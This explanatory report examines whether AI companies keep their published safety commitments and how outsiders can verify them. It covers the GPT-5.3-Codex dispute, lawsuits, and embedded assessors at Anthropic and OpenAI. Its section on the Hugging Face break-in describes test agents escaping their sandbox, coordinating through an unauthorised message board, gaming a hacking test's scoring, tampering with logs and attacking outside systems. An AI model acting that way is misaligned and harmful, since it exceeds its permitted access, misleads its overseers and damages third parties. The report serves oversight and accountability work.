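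The 53% is best read as the share of promises for which a careful outsider could find any public evidence. A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it, because the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did, except on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. Some signatories barely develop models at all, so the commitment suited them poorly. A point doesn't prove good conduct, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own statements and left out press reports and leaks.

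Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them. Companies could then report, perhaps six months later, what they had done about each one. They should also say whether they would have done the same without the commitment.

### Promises that companies kept

The central promise in most frameworks is to add safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went a little further by acting when tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. All three reported tighter security, controls on how they offered the models, and real-time monitoring, according to Bengio and colleagues.

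This is good evidence that a threshold can affect a company's decisions, although the description of the safeguards comes from the developers. A threshold in OpenAI's framework also prompted the company to pause some work on its Astra model in August 2026, but OpenAI itself decided how much to pause.

Promises with dates are easier to check. Anthropic published its first two risk reports within the interval its policy sets, which anyone can confirm from the documents. Publishing on time doesn't show whether the reasoning in a report is sound.

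### Promises that companies broke

The clearest broken promise is the one to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments had still published none after that deadline, and at least two of them, Mistral and Zhipu, had no full framework in mid-2026. Anyone can confirm that they missed the deadline without interpreting a threshold or inspecting a laboratory.

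Anthropic has admitted to small breaches of its first safety framework, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It later relaxed the deadline, arguing that it encouraged rushed work.

The eleven months in which Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractor conversations are harder to classify. The company's current policy promises to keep its protections against people seeking such weapons at least as robust as before, and those protections are weaker with the filters off.

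But the policy also lets Anthropic exempt trusted users from its filters and depart from the stated safeguards as long as it reports doing so. The disclosure rule worked, since the public learned of the gap from Anthropic itself, but it did not get the gap closed any sooner.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking that framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported both sides' arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

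The clause at issue concerns misalignment. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to have protections against the model causing harm by itself before using it internally on a large scale. Such harm could include deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before releasing the model.

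OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the protections only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that the model did not have that ability.

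The finding on autonomy was uncertain. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The critics have the better argument about the wording. The framework deals with long-range autonomy in a separate passage, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when an autonomous model is also rated High in any of the main risk areas. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that passage. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

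OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do serious damage that way. But the company could have amended the framework before releasing the model. Because it instead explained the intended meaning in the release documents, outsiders could not tell whether it had clarified an old rule or made an exception to it.

California's attorney general, whose office enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the alleged breach, and no ruling or fine appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which must write a plan of their own choosing, describe it honestly and follow it. A similar complaint about a newer model would have to be based on a different document, the Frontier Governance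 Framework that OpenAI published three months later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI relied on an isolated environment to contain the models, but AI agents running on them got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

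Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. CyberScoop reported that only a small number of staff used the model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

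OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed models in testing reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board; the testing continued |
| 7–13 July | The period that OpenAI later defined as the incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, made it public |
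| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |

The two early warnings come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the later dates come mostly from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so the behaviour did not arise solely from this one test.

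OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks (OpenAI, 2026). It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote that, apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

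About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate environments, used the message board without permission. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same investigation. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, although early accounts described an attempt to steal the answers.

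This gives outsiders much stronger evidence about the agents than OpenAI's word alone. But the investigators studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, not whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework. OpenAI's technical report focuses on technical lessons and on plans for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents.

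OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because, as Constantin reported, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. If that estimate is right, such monitoring could well have prevented the break-in.

It is hard to find a promise that OpenAI clearly broke by leaving the monitoring off. In the Preparedness Framework, monitoring is only a possible safeguard. The framework's rule on misalignment, the one in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, applies before "large-scale" internal use. OpenAI could say that a research model used by a handful of employees was not in large-scale use, and a critic could answer that 1,200 agents running at once was large enough. The framework does not specify whether "large-scale" refers to the number of people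 or the number of agents.

OpenAI's compliance document, published about six weeks before the break-in, makes no firmer commitment. It says the company's processes apply to internal models only "in some cases". It lists isolated environments as one example of how OpenAI protects model weights, but does not guarantee that agents will stay inside them.

This is therefore one of the cases where the published wording is too loose to settle whether the company followed its framework. That is a poor defence of the framework, because OpenAI had already written about this kind of danger and set thresholds in that area, yet its rules still left room for it to run a highly capable model without monitoring.

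SB 53 did not require the break-in to be reported as a critical safety incident. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was not catastrophic as the law defines it. The public learned what had happened because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

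OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after the governor had signed it, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even so, the proposal addresses a gap that the break-in exposed.

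Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Other developers may have had better containment, or they may have had incidents and not disclosed them. Because disclosure is mostly voluntary, a list of known incidents partly reflects which companies are willing to report them.

### Lawsuits and official investigations

Officials have mostly used older, broader laws to deal with these incidents. The table shows the legal basis of four actions and what is publicly known about the role of a published framework in each.

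| Action | Legal basis | Role of a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit against OpenAI, 16 November 2026 | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | The opening pages accuse OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies" but do not name the Preparedness Framework or SB 53 |
| Suit by Public Citizen and three other groups against five developers, 12 November 2026 | Unfair Competition Law | The opening pages rely on incidents and on executives' warnings, and name no framework |
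| Federal Trade Commission inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI, confirmed in October 2026 | Federal power over unfair or deceptive business practices | The agency reportedly asked for documents on safeguards; any role for a framework is not public |
| European Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | EU AI Act | Not yet public |

States began pressing OpenAI soon after the break-in. In the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. City & State PA (2026) reported that the coalition told the company it may have violated consumer protection, data privacy and other laws.

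California went further and sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also says that OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access to some critical ones.

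According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by handing over little beyond public material and redacted messages. The state still has to prove these allegations in court.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other developers have also disclosed escapes, which supports his point about the industry, but that point does not answer the more specific charge that OpenAI gave the public a misleading picture of its own safeguards.

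California's choice of laws makes sense because OpenAI's written promises are weak. To win a fine under SB 53 for breaking a framework, the state would have to identify a commitment that OpenAI failed to meet, and the company's wording makes that difficult. A public nuisance claim depends on the danger the conduct created, whatever OpenAI had promised. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so California can also use it to challenge misleading assurances. The state is asking for civil penalties and a court order that would make OpenAI change how it tests models.

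A published framework could still become evidence of what OpenAI told the public. California may also have another written promise to use. Attorney General Rob Bonta approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. OpenAI cannot rewrite that agreement by itself, as it can its voluntary framework.

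**Public Citizen and others.** The suit by four nonprofit groups names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and asks for a court order against the companies rather than damages. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups say that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint's sources attribute the false report to an Anthropic model.

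The groups argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. If the groups are right, a developer could follow every rule in its framework and still act unlawfully, because the rules are inadequate. The groups cite the companies' own warnings as evidence, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. Such warnings show that the companies knew of the danger, but the court would still have to decide whether developing the models is an unfair business practice.

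The **US Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

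A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the agency has found a violation. Much as in California, a framework could matter here even if it was voluntary. If a company told its customers it had a safeguard that it knew it lacked, the agency could treat the statement as deceptive.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Under the AI Act, the Commission would not have to show that either company broke a promise.

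The Commission may have trouble applying the Act to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI built it for internal research and never offered it to the public, so Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover it, according to The Next Web. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

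## Can outsiders check whether the promises are kept?

Anyone can check whether an AI company published a report on time, but it is much harder to check whether the report is accurate, because most of the evidence is inside the company. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outside researchers access to some of that evidence, but both companies kept a say in what the researchers could see and publish.

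### What it takes to check a promise

Readers can check some promises from public documents. For example, the dates on Anthropic's risk reports show whether the company has kept to its schedule for publishing them.

Other promises concern how a model behaves, so checking them requires access to the model. For example, a researcher with access to Meta's model and the BioTIER benchmark could check whether the model reaches the company's minimum score for handling dangerous biology questions safely. Testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is harder, because the researcher would need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and companies rarely share those.

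Outsiders can't check promises about security, internal use and decision-making without access to the company. Anthropic promises to share each complete risk report with at least 200 employees, which an outsider could confirm only from internal records. It also requires the board and the trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk. To check that, an outsider would have to know how much the argument influenced the executives, who may not have written it down.

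Access doesn't help if a promise is too vague to check. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An assessor could read every file at OpenAI and still not know whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, because OpenAI has not said what would be sufficient. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for METR, wants outsiders to put less effort into certifying companies' claims and more into producing new evidence about the risks.

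Outsiders can learn about a company's conduct in six main ways:

| Route | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own reports | The company's staff write them | Whatever the company has recorded | The company |
| Tests of a finished model | The company invites testers and supplies access | The model, often shortly before release | METR, for example, publishes its own summaries |
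| External review of a risk report | Anthropic chooses, with the trust's approval; METR took no payment for its latest review | Nearly the whole report | The reviewer, except for confidential information |
| Embedded assessors | The company chooses; some assessors refuse payment | Internal records, models and staff, within agreed limits | The assessor writes the report, but the company can ask for or make redactions |
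| Formal audit | The company hires the auditor | Records of whether the company followed set procedures | Mostly the company |
| Employees who speak up | Nobody chooses them, but the company pays their salaries | What they see at work | The employee, who may risk dismissal |

### What companies leave out of their own reports

A company knows more about its models than anyone else. Its reports sometimes contain embarrassing facts that no outsider could have found, such as Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors' missing bioweapon filters, but the company also decides what to leave out.

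Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for removing material from a public risk report, and says there may be others. The company promises to disclose every redaction and to try to give a short reason for each, but warns that many of these reasons will be very general.

A public report can also mislead through its choice of words. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

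METR used numbers from the private version to do its own calculation for one of Anthropic's early indicators, and got a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because doubling the pace of AI progress is one way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

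### Tests of a finished model

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. OpenAI chooses the subjects, and the testers use their own methods. For GPT-5, the subjects included hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving human overseers. METR published a summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests in June 2026 and a summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 tests in September.

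These tests can show whether a company has overlooked a dangerous ability, but they reveal little about how the company operates. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains these limits in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious harm inside a company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

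Apollo was preparing to work inside AI companies, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in supports the conclusion, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible, and no test before release would have caught the problem.

### External review of a risk report

Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers get a much fuller report than the public does. The company may remove material from the reviewers' copy only if the law forbids sharing it or the company must withhold it to protect its legal rights, so sensitivity alone is not enough.

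Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also say where they disagree and what else would reduce the risk. They assess the redactions in the public version, including whether any hide the basis of a disagreement. They cannot reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

METR has done several of these reviews. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for that review.

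METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that an outside reviewer can be blunt. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

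METR published this review on 8 May, more than two months after the risk report, along with an updated version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The review improved the public record but came too late to affect the decisions the report defended.

METR could not show readers all the evidence either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report drew heavily on unpublished material, such as Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this material through other projects with Anthropic, but it did not assess whether the company was right to keep it out of the report.

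### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An embedded assessor can look at what a company did as well as what it wrote. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

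On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

METR had been at Anthropic since 12 August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. By 29 October, its staff had done as much work as about two and a half people would do full-time in eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

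METR concluded that, since October 2025, Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's staff did not all agree on the conclusion, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

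METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed, and guessed about 80%. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiments may lead nowhere.

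**What METR did not check.** METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, although most Anthropic employees could use at least some of them. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public has no outside check of how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety.

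Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could say that it had done so and whether METR's own findings depended on the missing material. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, and details of forecasts and of what might slow progress down.

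Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public now had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

METR also disclosed conflicts of interest that could have affected that judgement. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

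On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this partly on what it expected of future models, which the policy allows, so the announcement does not show whether METR was right about July. The timing also does not show that METR's review led to the announcement.

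The announcement makes external review more important because Anthropic's duty to commission a full review depends partly on this threshold. Anthropic had not said that any earlier model had crossed it, so this rule did not require the company to seek METR's reviews. The next risk report is due by 14 February 2027 and could be the first the rule applies to.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thought METR had too few people for the job, and pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR.

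METR's record is good evidence against the worry that it would be too friendly. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate, and it disputed a statement in the August report that mattered a great deal to Anthropic. It also has other sources of money, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. However, METR depends on companies for access to their models, and it has said that this gives it something to lose.

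Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor can use the law to demand records, but METR had no way to make Anthropic continue the check on computing power. METR's main sanction is to tell the public that a company refused, which only works if the company cares about the publicity and its agreement with METR allows the disclosure.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", a pledge much like Amodei's. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table shows what each will examine.

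| Assessor | Subject | Length and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Problems during training, which it looks for by examining models' internal workings | A continuing collaboration, with researchers working inside OpenAI |
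| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | The first of two planned assessments; versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |

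Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and office space. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

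Transluce writes its own report, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Under a separate rule, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that such a model behaved like the one in the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell the board committee, which receives the complete report, but not the public.

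Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

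Goodfire is closer to a technical partner. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make training safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) compared this arrangement to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The assessors' access falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation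 with anyone else who approaches them.

These limits could affect what the assessors find. In June 2026, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents that were using an improvised message board, and the testing continued. An assessor who could read staff messages might have noticed that discussion and asked about it, while one with access to selected training records might never have known about it.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive research tools and models.

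OpenAI admitted these organisations voluntarily, and they can look at parts of training that outsiders have rarely seen. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors for that reason. But the published terms do not deliver what Altman promised in September. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and it will be fairer to judge OpenAI on whether those terms come closer to the pledge.

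In an earlier exercise at OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this. Unless the assessors return to check, the public has only OpenAI's word that the fixes work.

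### Formal audits

An auditor checks a company's actions against a fixed standard. That works well for a specific promise, such as sending a report to reviewers within a week, but badly for a promise to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe.

Anthropic itself commissions the yearly outside review of its procedures and does not promise in its policy to publish the result. OpenAI has promised summaries of its security audits, which cover only part of its framework.

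The White House accord requires its six signatories to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when announcing its own evaluators. But studying one training run, or a company's alignment tests, is different from auditing whether all its safety controls work. If companies count such a study as the required audit, they could meet the deadline without anyone having checked most of their framework.

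Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but the law sets rules for their independence. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic already applies a similar rule to reviewers of its risk reports. For embedded work, the AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under. Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI, so readers can compare them with those of other projects.

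### Employees who speak up

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its own rules. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of its policy in several ways, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company also promises that agreements not to criticise it will never stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that such an agreement exists.

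The 200 or more employees who receive the complete risk report can compare it with the public version and object if Anthropic has left out too much. But these safeguards are hard for outsiders to assess. Every quarter, Anthropic tells its board about reports of possible breaches, but it has not promised to tell the public how many there were.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after a dispute over contact with an outside evaluator. Announcing the dismissals on 9 October 2026, the company cited a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

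The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. Deciding would require seeing the messages to METR, the policies in force at the time and the findings of OpenAI's investigation. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and even a well-meant disclosure can break a reasonable rule. But whatever happened in this case, employees who do not know what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less.

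The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 do not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so an OpenAI employee who tells an embedded assessor about a problem may have less protection than one who tells the state. OpenAI's rule on unapproved conversations, which Apollo disclosed five weeks after the dismissals, also makes it hard for an employee to approach Apollo discreetly.

### Reasons for limits, and possible solutions

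Companies have good reasons for some of these limits. Every outside organisation that holds confidential data gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at its expense, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security. If assessors work on a company's premises and devices, as Transluce will, less data has to leave the company.

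Privacy is another reason, and it applies most directly to internal messages, which contain employees' personal remarks as well as evidence about safety. Apollo's arrangement is one compromise on what employees say, in which OpenAI can formally confirm a fact so that Apollo can publish it without relying on a private conversation.

Trade secrets are the hardest problem. The assessors most often respond by accepting redactions but insisting on the right to describe them. For example, before METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. In its later work at Anthropic, METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. Such a list tells readers what kinds of evidence were withheld, but they still cannot judge the evidence itself.

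Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Readers could also tell which assessors had been careful, and that would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and automated research shows why. A description of a monitoring system may help competitors become safer. A detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would let the public judge the danger of automated research, but it could also increase that danger by helping competitors speed up in the same way.

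Confidential disclosure to a public body would avoid part of that problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, and the company declined because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. Byrne replied on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that commercial sensitivity justified not publishing the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.
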